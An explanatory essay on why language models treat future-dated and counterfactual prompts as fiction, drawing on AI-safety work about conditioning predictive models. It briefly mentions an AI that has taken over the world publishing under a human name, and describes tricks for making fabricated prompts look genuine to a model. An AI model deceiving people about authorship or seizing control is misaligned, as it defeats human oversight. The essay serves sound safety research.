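# Why language models read future-dated and counterfactual prompts as fiction

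## What a language model does with a document from the future

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. A user supplies an opening, the *prompt*, and the program produces words that could plausibly follow it. Suppose the prompt is the header of a blog post:

> Lessons from ten years of alignment research
> Alignment Forum, 14 March 2050

The Alignment Forum is a website where researchers publish technical work on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what people intend. A model has trained on many of its posts, none of them from 2050, and could continue this header in at least four ways. It could give its best estimate of what a researcher will write in March 2050, based on where the field seems to be heading. It could write a science-fiction pastiche with a wise machine and a narrowly averted catastrophe. It could write an April Fools' post with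 jokes for the site's regular readers. Or it could write an ordinary article from the 2020s, with that decade's worries and vocabulary, under a 2050 date.

All four are competent continuations of the header. The real prediction is useful to someone who wants to learn about 2050, but the other three seem to be of little use.

### Prediction, conditioning and the training cutoff

Language models work on *tokens*, pieces of text about the size of a short word. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Multiplying the steps together gives a probability for a whole document:

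$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and the bar means "given". During pre-training, the first and longest phase of training, developers run the model over a very large collection of books, news articles, code and forum threads, and adjust it to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) calls a model that has had only this training a *base model*. Developers then usually train it further on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", reinforcing the replies they prefer, to produce an *assistant model* like those used in chatbots. Given the 2050 header, a base model can only continue the post, while an assistant model can also comment on it or question it.

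*Conditioning* means fixing some text, usually by putting it in the prompt, and letting the model predict the rest. Marks and colleagues describe an early way of getting an assistant out of a base model without changing the model itself. The developers put fourteen sample conversations, all with a helpful Assistant, before the user's question, which made another helpful reply the most likely continuation.

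The *training cutoff* is the date after which no text entered the model's training data. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Fable 5. The boundary is less sharp than a single date suggests. An older edition of Anthropic's *Models overview* says that Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data ran through July 2025, but that its knowledge was most extensive and reliable only through January 2025, presumably because people were still writing about the months in between. Relative to the model's training, anything after the cutoff is in the future, even if it has already happened, so a real newspaper from November 2026 is a future-dated document to Claude Fable 5.

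A base model's predictions reflect its training cutoff, even though nobody tells it the date. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave models the words "In [year] there" and examined the next verb. The model should favour "was" when the year is 1960, and "is" or "will" when the year is late enough. The model's implied present is the first year at which the present and future forms become more likely than the past ones. Across 13 base models, it fell within 0.85 years of the cutoff on average. Asking directly for the current year worked much worse on the base models they examined in detail. Two sizes of OLMo 2, a model with data up to December 2023, gave average answers between 2011 and 2016, and settled on 2023 only after the first round of assistant training.

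The same team then tried to change which year the model treats as the present by putting a different current year in the prompt. The year the model stated matched the prompt 94.6% of the time, across 351 target years, but the year implied by its verb tense matched only 1.7% of the time. So a model can repeat a date correctly and still choose its verbs as if the year hadn't changed. The test covers only verb tense in one short sentence frame, so it doesn't settle how a model reads a whole document, but it is a reason not to expect that typing "2050" into a header will by itself make the model treat 2050 as the present.

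### What kind of document is this?

To continue a text well, a model has to work out what sort of text it is. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that a model predicting the next word can infer the likely writer's beliefs, goals and other properties from the text so far, and that these inferences shape what the model writes. A model can infer the document's date, genre and purpose in the same way, and these inferences also affect the continuation. A parody and a work of history may both open with a sober title and a date, then differ widely by the third paragraph, so a model given only the opening has to continue it as one or the other before the text shows which it is.

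In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a long study of how one might use powerful predictors safely, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues show that a small change to a prompt can change what a model infers about the document. They gave a version of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The model wrote that, unfortunately, no single solution exists. That is a fair prediction, since an article with that title written in 2023 would very probably not contain a solution. They then put "ARC Technical Report:" in front of the title, ARC being the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit. This time the model wrote that the report "presents a full solution" and outlined its contents.

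The ARC label did not lead the model to solve the problem, but it changed the kind of document the model was continuing, from a general-interest essay to a report by people who might at least attempt a solution. The example is limited because it rests on single samples and because the model had already had assistant training, so its behaviour may not be pure prediction. A footnote adds that an earlier draft used a future date in place of the ARC label, and that Hubinger and colleagues removed that example after further tests convinced them that the effect "wasn't clearly real".

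For the 2050 header, the possible inferences come down to three:

- The *fiction reading* treats the prompt as a story, speculation or parody that someone wrote before the training cutoff. The science-fiction pastiche and the April Fools' post both belong here.
- The *genuine reading* treats the prompt as a real record from the date or situation it claims.
- The *misdated reading* treats the prompt as a real present-day document that carries a wrong date.

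The readings differ in what the model is predicting, either what a researcher will write in 2050 or what someone writing now would put under that date. The output does not always show which. Hubinger and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5, asked for a text from the future, tended to use "today" for the actual present, even under explicit instructions to do otherwise. That looks as if the model treated the document as a present-day text with the wrong date, though a careless novelist might make the same slip. Accuracy does not separate the readings either, since a story from 2024 can turn out right about 2050, and a model's attempt to predict a real 2050 post can be entirely wrong.

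### The camera

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment from Paul Christiano and others. A diamond sits in a vault, a camera watches it, and a model learns to predict what the camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen with a picture of it in front of the lens, the correct prediction is still an image of a diamond. The model predicts the camera's image, so the diamond matters only insofar as it affects that image.

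People write about some events in the world, and some of that writing reaches the internet. Developers collect part of it, filter it and cut it into tokens. The *camera* is the model's representation of this whole process, which plays the part of a lens. To predict the tokens well, a model needs some representation of both the world that produced them and the process in between.

When a model is conditioned on a prompt, it treats the prompt as something the camera has recorded and infers what state of the world most probably led to that recording. The inference depends on what the model has already learned. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a prompt reporting that Evan Hubinger, their lead author, has left the San Francisco Bay Area. A model that has little information about him might infer that he went home to his family, but one that has learned he grew up in the Bay Area needs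 another explanation and might infer that there was an earthquake.

We can therefore condition a language model only on observations, not on facts about the world. A header dated 2050 shows only that a page bearing that date turned up in the data, not that the year is 2050. Some observations are such strong evidence for a fact that the difference hardly matters. For example, a news page reporting last night's election result makes it very likely that an election took place. A date is weaker evidence because anyone can type one. A web address or timestamp attached to the document would help, but it is also an observation, and someone could have faked it or got it wrong.

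The model in the vault sees its frames in order, so its ordinary job is to predict the future. A language model learns to predict later tokens from earlier ones within a document, but the documents themselves need not come in date order. The model has to estimate when a text was collected, as it does other hidden facts. If it represents the camera as stopping at some date, then under that representation a genuine page from 2050 could never have been recorded, and the header must have some other explanation, even if it looks serious.

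Hubinger and colleagues think a language model might learn to make real predictions about the future. Pre-training data already spans many years, and developers sometimes take a model trained on data up to 2021 and train it further on data from 2022. But their best guess in 2023 was that the models of the day mostly did not make such predictions. They added that this was hard to check without good tools for looking inside a model.

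### Two kinds of prompt

The genuine reading matters because several researchers hoped to use it. If a model could predict what will be on the Alignment Forum in 2050, people could read the research now and, as Hubinger and colleagues put it, "pull forward insights from the future". Other proposals asked for worlds where history went differently. Jermyn (2022), in *Conditioning Generative Models*, sketched a prompt in which humanity bans research on more capable machine learning in the year 2000, spends 2% of its income on alignment, and produces a textbook with the solution in the year 4000. Independent researchers and proof-checking machines then verify the solution over another century. The prompt ends where the contents of the textbook would begin. The appeal is getting the results of two thousand years of careful work in an afternoon. But the plan depends on the model giving the textbook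 that those researchers would have written, rather than a present-day author's idea of it, which people can already get without the model.

These proposals involve two kinds of prompt, which are hard to read as genuine for different reasons. A *future-dated document*, such as the 2050 post, need not contradict anything in the training data. Someone may well write an Alignment Forum post in March 2050, and a developer in 2051 could collect it. Only the date makes the document hard to read as genuine. The same holds for a prompt in *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022), an excerpt from the last public broadcast before an asteroid strikes the Earth. That future is unlikely, but it could follow from the present. The post proposed the prompt in the hope that a powerful model would work out how society had changed by then, and even how long before the impact the broadcast would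 have to go out if communications were going to fail.

A model has even less reason to read a *counterfactual or impossible account* as genuine. Machine learning research continued after 2000, and the training data is full of it, so a genuine record of the ban will never appear. Anyone who wrote about the ban must have made it up. Other accounts could not be true in any year. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a video containing subtle violations of the laws of physics. A model conditioned on it might conclude that it is looking at a scene from an animated film, which is hard to call a mistake, since animation is the best explanation for such footage.

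Jermyn's textbook is both counterfactual and future-dated, with a past that did not happen and a date two thousand years in the future. The distinction still matters because a remedy for one kind of prompt may not help with the other. Teaching a model to trust dates might help with the 2050 post, but it would not make the ban of 2000 more believable.

There are four main views about what to make of all this:

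1. The fiction reading is correct, because everything in the training data that claims to come from 2050 is the work of someone writing before the cutoff, and a model that weighs the probabilities properly should predict more of the same.
2. A more convincing prompt is enough, because each further observation, such as a reliable newspaper's report on the same document, makes a hoax or a story harder to sustain as the explanation.
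3. Only training can fix the problem, for instance by showing the model its documents in order of date or by attaching a trustworthy date to each one, so that a future date comes to mean what it appears to mean.
4. The fiction reading may do little harm, because a story can carry a forecast: Pham and Cunningham (2024), in *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future*, report that ChatGPT-4 forecast events of 2022 more accurately when they asked it for stories set in the future than when they asked it directly.

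## The case that fiction is the right reading

Suppose a base model's training data ends in January 2026. Some pages in that data are dated 2035: chapters of science-fiction novels, forecasters' scenarios, April Fools' posts, and a few ordinary pages on which somebody typed 2035 instead of 2025. None of them was written in 2035. The model has therefore seen many documents dated after its training cutoff, and every one of those dates was false. A good predictor should expect the date to be false again when a new prompt is dated after the cutoff. If this is correct, more capable models will still read such prompts as fiction, perhaps with more confidence.

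Hubinger and colleagues, who would like to use the genuine reading, accept much of this. A model asked for an Alignment Forum post from 2030 might predict a page that fits the request but was written in the present. In that case, they write, "fiction is a very likely result of that process".

### The calculation

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, makes the argument more exact. The prompt is the evidence and the three readings are competing explanations of it. Each reading gets a weight: how common documents of that kind are, multiplied by how often such a document would open in this way. The probability of a reading is its share of the total weight:

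$$P(r \mid \text{page}) = \frac{P(r)\,P(\text{page} \mid r)}{\sum_{r'} P(r')\,P(\text{page} \mid r')}$$

Here $r$ is one of the readings, and the sum in the denominator runs over all three. The weights below are for a sober technical page dated 14 March 2035. They are illustrative and don't come from measurements of any model.

| Reading | Where the page came from | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
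| Fiction | Someone before the cutoff wrote a story, speculation or parody | 900 | 90% |
| Misdated | Someone before the cutoff wrote a real page and got the date wrong | 90 | 9% |
| Genuine | Someone wrote a real page in March 2035 | 10 | 1% |

The split between the fiction and misdated readings is debatable. A dry technical page looks more like a real document with a mistyped date than part of a novel, so perhaps the misdated reading deserves more weight. This would make little difference to anyone who wants to learn about 2035, because under both readings the model writes what somebody before the training cutoff would have written.

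The model does not have to settle on one reading before it starts writing. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, the introduction to a collection of articles built on the ideas of a pseudonymous researcher called Janus, describes a base model as standing in for whatever process produced the text. The model usually lacks the information to tell which process that was. Its prediction is therefore an average over the readings:

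$$P(\text{continuation} \mid \text{page}) = \sum_r P(r \mid \text{page})\,P(\text{continuation} \mid \text{page}, r)$$

With the weights in the table, an ideal predictor would make a real attempt at 2035 in about one of every hundred samples. A thousand samples would include about ten such attempts, but they wouldn't be labeled. Each sample also tends to settle into one explanation as it continues. If the first paragraph happens to contain a joke, the joke becomes evidence of parody, and the predictor gives that explanation more weight in everything that follows.

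The training data contains no genuine page from 2035, but the genuine reading still gets 1%, which reflects the model's uncertainty about the process that turns the world into its training text. Data collection may have run longer than it seems, or developers may add later documents.

Training does not necessarily remove that uncertainty. Suppose a model gives the genuine reading a probability $q$, and that reading gives almost no probability to the text that actually follows. The model's loss on each future-dated document then rises by $-\log_2(1-q)$ bits, where one bit corresponds to halving the probability of the right text. The increase is one bit when $q$ is 50%, but only about 0.0145 bits when $q$ is 1%, spread over a document that may be thousands of tokens long. Training therefore pushes much harder against a high probability for the genuine reading than against a small one.

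### A camera that stops

A model might instead treat its training data as having a strict end date. Then no page from March 2035 could have reached the training data, and the genuine weight is 0 instead of 10. Fiction rises to 900 out of 990, or about 91%, and misdated takes the remaining 9%. Further evidence multiplies the weights, so it can increase a weight of 10 but not a weight of 0. This model would have to treat even an authentic page from 2035, with every detail correct, as a forgery.

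Probably no model has such a sharp boundary. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model is presumably somewhat uncertain about when its data collection stopped. But the later a date is, the more certain the model probably is that its data ended before then. A model may be unsure whether its data ended in January or June 2026 and still be practically certain that it ended before 2035. A strict end date would then describe fairly well how the model treats a page from 2035, but not how it treats next month's newspaper.

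We can't tell from a model's output whether it gives zero probability or only a small one to the page really being from 2035. Language models give every token some probability, so a model will always give some to the sentences that a real 2035 page would contain. But all of that probability could come from the possibilities that the page is fiction or misdated, since a novelist might write those sentences too.

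The argument shows that the fiction reading is right as a prediction about the training data. But users also give the model real articles from after the cutoff, and for these the reading is false, even though all of the model's training data supports it. Whether this counts as an error depends on what the model has learned to predict. It is a mistake about the world if the model has learned to predict documents in general, but not if it has learned to predict only what the collection process behind its training data would have recorded, because such an article is then outside its task.

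### Wentworth's argument about other worlds

The calculation so far concerns dates, but John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has made a broader argument about prompts that describe a different world. He was discussing a plan to have a GPT-style model predict the alignment research that he or a colleague would publish in 2050. One danger is that if AI takes over the world before then, an accurate prediction of a post from that year would be a prediction of whatever the AI publishes under a human name. It would be safer to ask about a world in which researchers work undisturbed for decades.

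Wentworth argued that a prompt alone cannot pose a question about a different world. A prompt selects the text that begins in a certain way from all the text the model predicts to exist. A question about a different world requires different predictions about what text exists, and getting those would require changing the model's internals.

A commenter objected that the training data is full of fiction set in other worlds, along with historical and mistaken texts that don't describe the present one. Wentworth replied that authors in our world wrote all of it. A present-day author can imagine what a researcher in a safer world would write in 2050, but doesn't know what that researcher would have discovered. If anyone here did know, we wouldn't need to ask the model.

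The commenter then pointed out that the model, given "a post from a researcher in 2050", could infer that it was continuing a story and follow the conventions of science fiction, or infer that it was continuing a factual post and extrapolate current trends. The commenter said that we can't set this interpretation directly, but that enough prompting should come close to doing so.

Wentworth accepted this for future dates but not for other worlds. The posts in the training data span several years, so a model could plausibly learn how they change over time and extrapolate to 2050. But every training document comes from our world, so the data has no variation that could teach a model what writing from a safer world is like. Whatever opening we type, the text that follows it in our world was almost certainly written by someone in our world.

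He allowed one exception, a prompt containing a computer program that simulates researchers in a safe environment. The correct continuation would then be the program's output, which is what those researchers would write. But to write such a program, we would already have to know how to simulate researchers without the language model.

The concession about 2050 concerns the model's ability to work out what genuine documents from that year would look like, so the argument can still apply to ordinary future-dated documents. A model could be very good at predicting how research posts will have changed by 2050 and still assign only a 1% chance to the page being one. In the calculation above, learning how posts change improves the model's estimate of what a genuine page would contain, without making the page more likely to be genuine.

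The commenter's reply is similarly limited, because prompting can favour the genuine interpretation only if the model already gives it some weight. A model with some uncertainty about its camera gives a little weight to the 2050 post being genuine, so the reply may well succeed there. It is less likely to succeed for a post from a world that never existed, because the model gives that post much less weight.

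*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* starts from a more hopeful view, in which a prompt describes a property of a world and the model samples from the most likely worlds with that property. The post stresses that the model stays close to the world of its training data. If asked for a lot of paperclips, the model describes someone buying them in a shop, because that is how people usually get them.

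The post also describes a time-travel trick based on a Harry Potter fan novel. You arrange to receive a note from your future self with the password to a system, and you commit to altering the note before you send it back if the password is wrong. This is meant to leave only histories in which the note is correct, but a simpler history is also consistent, in which the note is just a warning not to mess with time.

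The trick shows what can go wrong with the post's example, the last public broadcast before an asteroid strikes the Earth. The person writing the prompt hopes that such a text could only come from a world with an asteroid, but a screenwriter could also have written it, in a world much closer to ours.

### Combining causes that never occurred together

One can also dispute Wentworth's claim that the training data contains no relevant variation. Hubinger and colleagues picture a predictive model as a network of hidden states that each correspond to some aspect of the world and together produce what the camera records. Such a model might represent the writer's decade, the strictness of regulation and the purpose of the document separately. It could then combine them in ways absent from its training data, much as someone who has seen red cars and blue bicycles can imagine a red bicycle.

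This reply applies well to Adam Jermyn's prompt in *Conditioning Generative Models*, which describes a world that bans machine learning research in 2000. The prompt compares that world's oversight of risky software to the oversight of software on aeroplanes. No text from the world of the ban exists, but there are many real documents about aviation rules, controlled substances and research programmes that lasted for generations. All training documents come from one world, but they differ from each other in many of the ways the world of the ban differs from ours.

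This is a good answer to the claim that a model could not know what writing from another world would look like, but training never directly rewards such combinations. Suppose one model combines the causes sensibly and works out what two thousand years of cautious research would produce, while another falls back on clichés about wise scholars. No training document comes from the world of the ban, so training never tests which model predicts its writing better. We would have to hope that the habits a model learns on real documents carry over.

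Jermyn acknowledged that much depends on the model's robustness to conditioning, without which most of the exciting uses become less plausible. In a follow-up, *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions* (2022), Jermyn dropped the assumption of a perfect model and asked what would still be possible if we could not condition on worlds too different from our own.

*Counterfactual reasoning* (2023) offers some early evidence on whether models follow a supposition or only react to its wording. It tested five pre-trained language models, partly on items from psycholinguistic experiments. The models could consistently override real-world knowledge when a sentence described a counterfactual situation. For most of them, though, the effect seemed to come largely from simple word cues. A word in the supposition made related words more likely, whether or not the model had worked out what the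 supposition implied. When the tests controlled for both world knowledge and word cues, only GPT-3 still responded to the finer points of counterfactual language, and word associations affected its answers too. The models are old and the sentences were short, so the result is weak evidence about current systems. It does show that a continuation can fit a counterfactual prompt even when the model has not reasoned about the counterfactual world.

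Even if a model combines causes well, it still has to infer where the document came from. It might work out in detail what a textbook from the year 4000 would contain, and still attribute the text to a well-informed novelist.

The discussion of Wentworth's argument also produced an example of an unlikely world that a model might not read as fiction. Suppose a prompt reports the weather for a long series of days, such as rain on 14 August, sun on the 15th and rain again on the 16th. Any exact sequence that long is extremely improbable, but each report is ordinary and nobody would take the list for a story. One participant suggested choosing the weather so that it changed voter turnout in key districts and brought in politicians who favoured strict limits on AI. The prompt would then lead to a very different world without containing anything that looked strange.

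Improbability alone is not enough to make a model prefer the fiction reading. Some other explanation also has to predict the text better than the assumption that it is genuine. Ten coins lying on a table, all heads, illustrate this. The chance of throwing ten heads is 1 in 1,024, the same as for any particular sequence of heads and tails, but only the row of heads makes us think that somebody arranged the coins.

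Random weather is like a mixed series of coin flips, because an author has no reason to invent that particular sequence. Jermyn's ban is more like ten heads in a row, because it is just what someone interested in AI alignment would make up. The weather plan could fail in the same way if the reported weather were too convenient. The participant who proposed it worried that a model might notice the pattern and infer that a powerful AI was controlling the weather.

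### Accounts that could not be true

The case for the fiction reading is strongest when no version of the world could make the prompt true, as with the physics-breaking video that Hubinger and colleagues describe. The video could be genuine only if well-tested physics were wrong and an ordinary camera had happened to record the failure, whereas any animator could have made it. Changing the model's training cutoff would not alter this, because a film will still be the better explanation in 2035.

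The violation is often unintentional. The person writing the prompt wants the model to condition on a realistic scene, but makes the footage themselves and gets a shadow or a falling object slightly wrong. Hubinger and colleagues suggest having a second AI produce the footage, if it is good enough to avoid such mistakes. But the predictive model might then recognise the second AI's work and start predicting more of that AI's output instead of the real world.

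Their alternative is to use the second AI as a judge. To condition on a dog, we would tell the predictive model that the judge reports a dog in the picture, without supplying a picture. The model then fills in the details, so we cannot get them wrong. This should work for dogs, but it would do little for a truly impossible event, since a mistaken judge is a better explanation than a broken law of physics.

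Another possible explanation is that the text is a prompt. Hubinger and colleagues note that the training data very likely contains prompts that people wrote for predictive models, together with the results. A model may therefore treat a sufficiently unlikely account as one that someone wrote to extract a prediction. It might then continue with whatever that person would have added to the prompt.

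Jermyn's textbook prompt has this problem in an unusually literal form, because the prompt is itself on the internet. It ends with "The contents of the textbook are:", and the next sentence in the original post is Jermyn's explanation that "this is basically a way of getting a 'Textbook from the Future'". A model trained on the post could reasonably predict that sentence, and the prediction would be correct for the only document in which the prompt has actually appeared.

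Hubinger and colleagues also consider removing the training data that makes a prompt implausible. For the ban of 2000, developers would have to filter out machine learning research from the following decades. The model would then have less evidence against the ban, unless it detected the gap and started predicting filtered text.

A single detail can change what kind of text a model predicts, even halfway through. *Janus' GPT Wrangling* (2022), Scott Alexander's report on Janus's experiments, describes this happening with GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. While writing a story set in the Victorian era, GPT-3 would mistakenly have a character take out her cell phone. It then had to predict what kind of text would contain both a Victorian setting and a phone. A straightforward historical story no longer fitted, but a dream sequence, science fiction or a simulation did. So the characters would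 begin to discuss the inconsistencies in their world and wonder whether they were dreaming or in a simulation.

This is the same inference as in the physics video example, and a sensible one, since human authors who put a phone in Victorian London usually have a reason. But the evidence is anecdotal. Alexander repeats Janus's account without saying how often this happened, and he calls the most striking story in the piece a "rigged demo" because Janus chose among many branching continuations and Alexander then quoted the best parts. The Victorian text was also fiction before the phone appeared, so the example shows a model switching genres, which is a smaller step than ceasing to treat a document as real.

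Alexander also describes a case in which GPT-3 correctly explained an oddity in its own text. It sometimes got stuck repeating the same words, then added that the passage was an example of text from a language model. It could do this because its training data included discussions of GPT-2, an earlier model that got stuck in the same way. The training data contains no such true explanation for a real page from 2035, only stories, forecasts, jokes and misprints.

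## The case that a more convincing prompt is enough

Someone who sees an incredible headline usually looks for a second source. If other newspapers carry the story and it is still there the next day, a hoax becomes hard to believe. Hubinger and colleagues expect similar corroboration to work on a predictive model. They list the risk that the model treats a prompt as fiction under "Some minor challenges" and think it is unlikely to be very severe in the long run.

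Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a post called "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)". The title would suit an April Fools' post well, but someone might also type it in earnest to get a textbook out of a model. The user therefore has to add observations that fit only the real textbook. Hubinger and colleagues call this "getting more cameras", because more information about the situation around the page leaves fewer possible explanations for the text.

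### The framing tricks

A *framing trick* is anything a user adds to a prompt to try to get the model to read it as genuine rather than as fiction. The simplest tricks use dates, showing that a page was not published on April 1st and that the same page was still up on several later days. Pranks cluster on April 1st and their authors tend to admit to them soon afterwards, so an uncorrected copy from mid-May makes a prank much less likely. It doesn't make a novel less likely, because a page in a novel can stay up for as long as the plot requires.

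The prompt can also include detailed technical analysis of the textbook from other sources, such as a reviewer's repair of a gap in a chapter 4 proof, which a parodist would rarely bother to write. But the user has to write this review without knowing what is in the book. They can either keep it vague enough that a parodist could have written it, or invent details of chapter 4 that the model then has to follow.

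News reports from several reliable outlets can make a prompt more convincing, because reporters and editors are expected to catch hoaxes. A false story about a solution to AI alignment is much less likely to get past all of them than to be posted by one person as a joke. However, novels also contain news reports, so a model could still read the prompt as fiction.

The most technical suggestion is to include cryptographically signed testimonials in which alignment researchers state that the textbook contains a valid solution. A cryptographic signature is a string of characters that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given text, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. This is the only trick on the list that a novelist can't copy, because a made-up signature fails the check. But the check requires arithmetic on very long numbers, and a model that can't do it can't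 tell a real signature from a fake one. To convince a model that can, the user would need real researchers to sign an endorsement of a book that doesn't exist. Some might agree, but their signatures would prove only that they had signed, possibly to help a colleague with a prompt.

Finally, the user can name an institution in the title. Adding the "ARC Technical Report" label changed GPT-3.5's output from an evasive essay to an apparent attempt at a solution. Hubinger and colleagues used the first output from each prompt and had the software choose the most probable token at every step, so they didn't cherry-pick the results. They also tried some of these prompts on davinci, a base model. Its output tended to be repetitive at that setting, but it also suggested that a real solution was unlikely to follow the title without the label. They don't report how adding the ARC label affected davinci's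 output.

This is only weak evidence that a trick can get a model to treat a future document as genuine. ARC already existed in 2023, so the label only changed which kind of present-day document GPT-3.5 predicted. A future date would have tested the harder step, but they withdrew that version. Hubinger and colleagues also warn that the label yields a prediction of an article that *claims* to solve alignment, which may not be the model's best attempt at solving it.

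### Style and future detail

The earlier calculation gave a 1% probability that a page dated 14 March 2035 is genuine. Suppose the user now writes the opening in a realistic style, with a dry abstract and a grant number, and that such an opening is 30 times more likely in a real document than in a story. A misdated page is also a real document, so the factor of 30 applies to it as well as to a genuine page from 2035. The probability that the page is misdated rises to 69%, while the probability that it is genuine rises to only 8%. The most likely output is therefore a competent article from the 2020s with the wrong year on it.

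To rule out a mistyped date, the user adds references to events after the training cutoff, such as a conference held in 2033. Suppose half of all stories set in 2035 would contain such a reference, as would half of all genuine pages from that year. An ordinary article with a mistyped year would almost never contain one, so the misdated reading gets a likelihood of 0.005.

| Reading | Starting weight | After realistic style | After references to later events |
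|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 900 (90%) | 900 (23%) | 450 (73%) |
| Misdated | 90 (9%) | 2,700 (69%) | 13.5 (2%) |
| Genuine | 10 (1%) | 300 (8%) | 150 (24%) |

A realistic style alone favours a misdated present-day document, and details of later events alone favour fiction, because each counts against only one of the alternatives to a genuine document. The realistic style improves the odds of genuine against fiction from 1:90 to 1:3 but leaves the odds of genuine against misdated at 1:9. Adding the later events raises those 1:9 odds to about 11:1 but leaves the odds against fiction at 1:3.

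Still, the probability of the genuine reading has risen from 1% to 24%, so an ideal predictor would now make a real attempt at 2035 in about one sample out of four. Another observation that was 28 times as likely on a genuine page as on either of the others would raise it to 90%. That is less than five bits of evidence, so it seems reasonable to hope that a few more observations will be enough.

But the calculation depends heavily on the factor of 30. If novelists imitate abstracts and grant numbers well enough that the style is only three times as likely in real documents as in fiction, the same two steps put the genuine reading at 3% and fiction at 96%. Details that a novelist can copy do little to distinguish the two readings. A user inventing a page from 2035 can't type anything a novelist couldn't, so a trick has to rely on things that novelists could do but rarely bother with, like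 the review of chapter 4.

### Several witnesses, one author

Adding more observations helps only if they are to some degree independent. For two observations $e_1$ and $e_2$, the odds work out as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{genuine} \mid e_1, e_2)}{P(\text{fiction} \mid e_1, e_2)} = \frac{P(\text{genuine})}{P(\text{fiction})} \times \frac{P(e_1 \mid \text{genuine})}{P(e_1 \mid \text{fiction})} \times \frac{P(e_2 \mid \text{genuine}, e_1)}{P(e_2 \mid \text{fiction}, e_1)}$$

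The last factor measures how surprising the second observation is once the first is known. Suppose the odds are 1:3, as in the table, and we add five newspaper reports, each three times as likely if the page is genuine. If the reports are independent, their factors multiply to 243 and the odds become 81:1. But an author who has invented one newspaper report can easily invent four more, so the first report still multiplies the odds by three, the other four barely change them, and the odds end up near 1:1.

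Hubinger and colleagues write that we might want to condition on an article being observed at nytimes.com, "rather than just saying 'New York Times'", though they add that such conditions are hard to impose on current models. Their discussion assumes future models that can take in observations from almost any source. For such models, "getting more cameras" could work even if writing a longer prompt does not, because a second camera would be a separate channel that whoever wrote the page does not control. In an ordinary prompt, the page, the five reports and the endorsements all arrive in one block of text that one person could have typed.

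Experiments with conflicting sources suggest that models respond to a source's reputation but are poor at telling independent confirmation from repetition. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight assistant models two tables about a fictional person, building or event that disagreed on one detail, and asked which detail was right. They then attributed each table to an invented source and measured the change in the answer probabilities. All 13 models favored a table with a source over one without. Overall, the models favored government agencies most, then newspapers, then individuals, and they favored newspapers with a larger circulation over those with a smaller one.

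This supports the advice to cite reliable outlets, but the next experiment complicates it. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against two identical tables from different social media users, and every model switched to the social media version, with an average shift of about 34 percentage points. When a single table named both users in its heading, the shift was only about 6 points and the models stayed with the government version. When one user's table appeared twice, with no second user, the shift was 30 points, so the models were mostly reacting to repeated text.

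A prompt that shows the same page on five different days might therefore shift a model's answers considerably, though not because the model has inferred that a hoax would have been exposed by then. The experiment also had models choose between two equally plausible claims about things that don't exist, rather than judge whether a document was authentic. A model can favor one newspaper's version of events while treating the whole prompt as invented.

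### Evidence that looks like a prompt

Adding too much evidence can also make a prompt less convincing. Genuine pages rarely come with proof that they are genuine. A text that opens with dated copies of a web page, five news reports and a dozen signed endorsements, all about one textbook, looks like something a person put together to get an AI to write the textbook. The model may then treat the whole text as a prompt, as it might with Jermyn's textbook.

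The calculation can include this prompt explanation as a fourth possibility, with a starting weight of 0.1, a hundredth of the genuine explanation's. People who write such prompts also use a realistic style and future detail, so after those two steps its weight is 1.5, about 0.25% of the total. Suppose the user now adds the file of proof, and that such files come with three in a thousand genuine pages, one in a thousand stories or misdated pages, and half of all prompts. The genuine explanation is now level with fiction at 27% each, as the user hoped, but the prompt explanation has risen to 45% and is the most likely of the four.

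A model may continue the prompt with a sixth news report or another endorsement and never start the textbook. Fine-tuning the model on the desired situation does not remove this problem, because someone still has to ask the fine-tuned model a question, and it could extend the question instead of answering it.

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two habits that a model might learn from training for responding when it recognises that someone is asking for a prediction. It might work out what its cameras would show if the described situation were real, or it might continue the request. Which habit it learns depends on its inductive biases, the tendency of training to favour one rule over another when both fit the data. Hubinger and colleagues are quite uncertain about this but find the first habit plausible. They also expect AI companies to solve the problem of models continuing the request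 for their own reasons, since a model that only writes longer prompts isn't useful.

Companies have largely trained chatbots to answer the questions they are asked. But this doesn't make them treat news reports in a prompt as genuine, because an assistant that can recognise a user's request can also recognise that the user supplied the reports.

### Filtering the prompt and leaving things out

The alternative is to write a prompt that the model can't distinguish from a real page. Hubinger and colleagues discuss training a *discriminator*, a second model that classifies inputs as real observations or written prompts. The user writes many versions of the page from 2035 and keeps only those that the discriminator classifies as real. This works only if the discriminator detects fabrications at least as well as the main model does. Otherwise the filter passes pages that the main model will recognize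 as fabricated.

Small classifiers already do fairly well at the related task of telling authentic historical passages from imitations by language models. The one in *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models represent the past, was right about 88% of the time on unseen passages and 90% of the time on imitations by models that were not in its training data. *Chronologic* nevertheless advises against giving this measure much weight, because fine-tuning a model seems to improve its score relatively easily. If fine-tuning can produce imitations that get past a small classifier, passing such a filter is weak evidence of how a much stronger model will read them.

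Stronger models are hard to fool about whether a human or an AI wrote a text. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that they can tell from a single document. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did about as well on 200 stories that appeared after their training cutoffs as detectors did on the study's other fiction. Changing every year in 190 documents to 2026 made no difference to frontier models' predictions, so they apparently relied on the prose rather than the dates. If a user has an AI write the news reports and the technical commentary, a strong model will probably notice that an AI wrote them.

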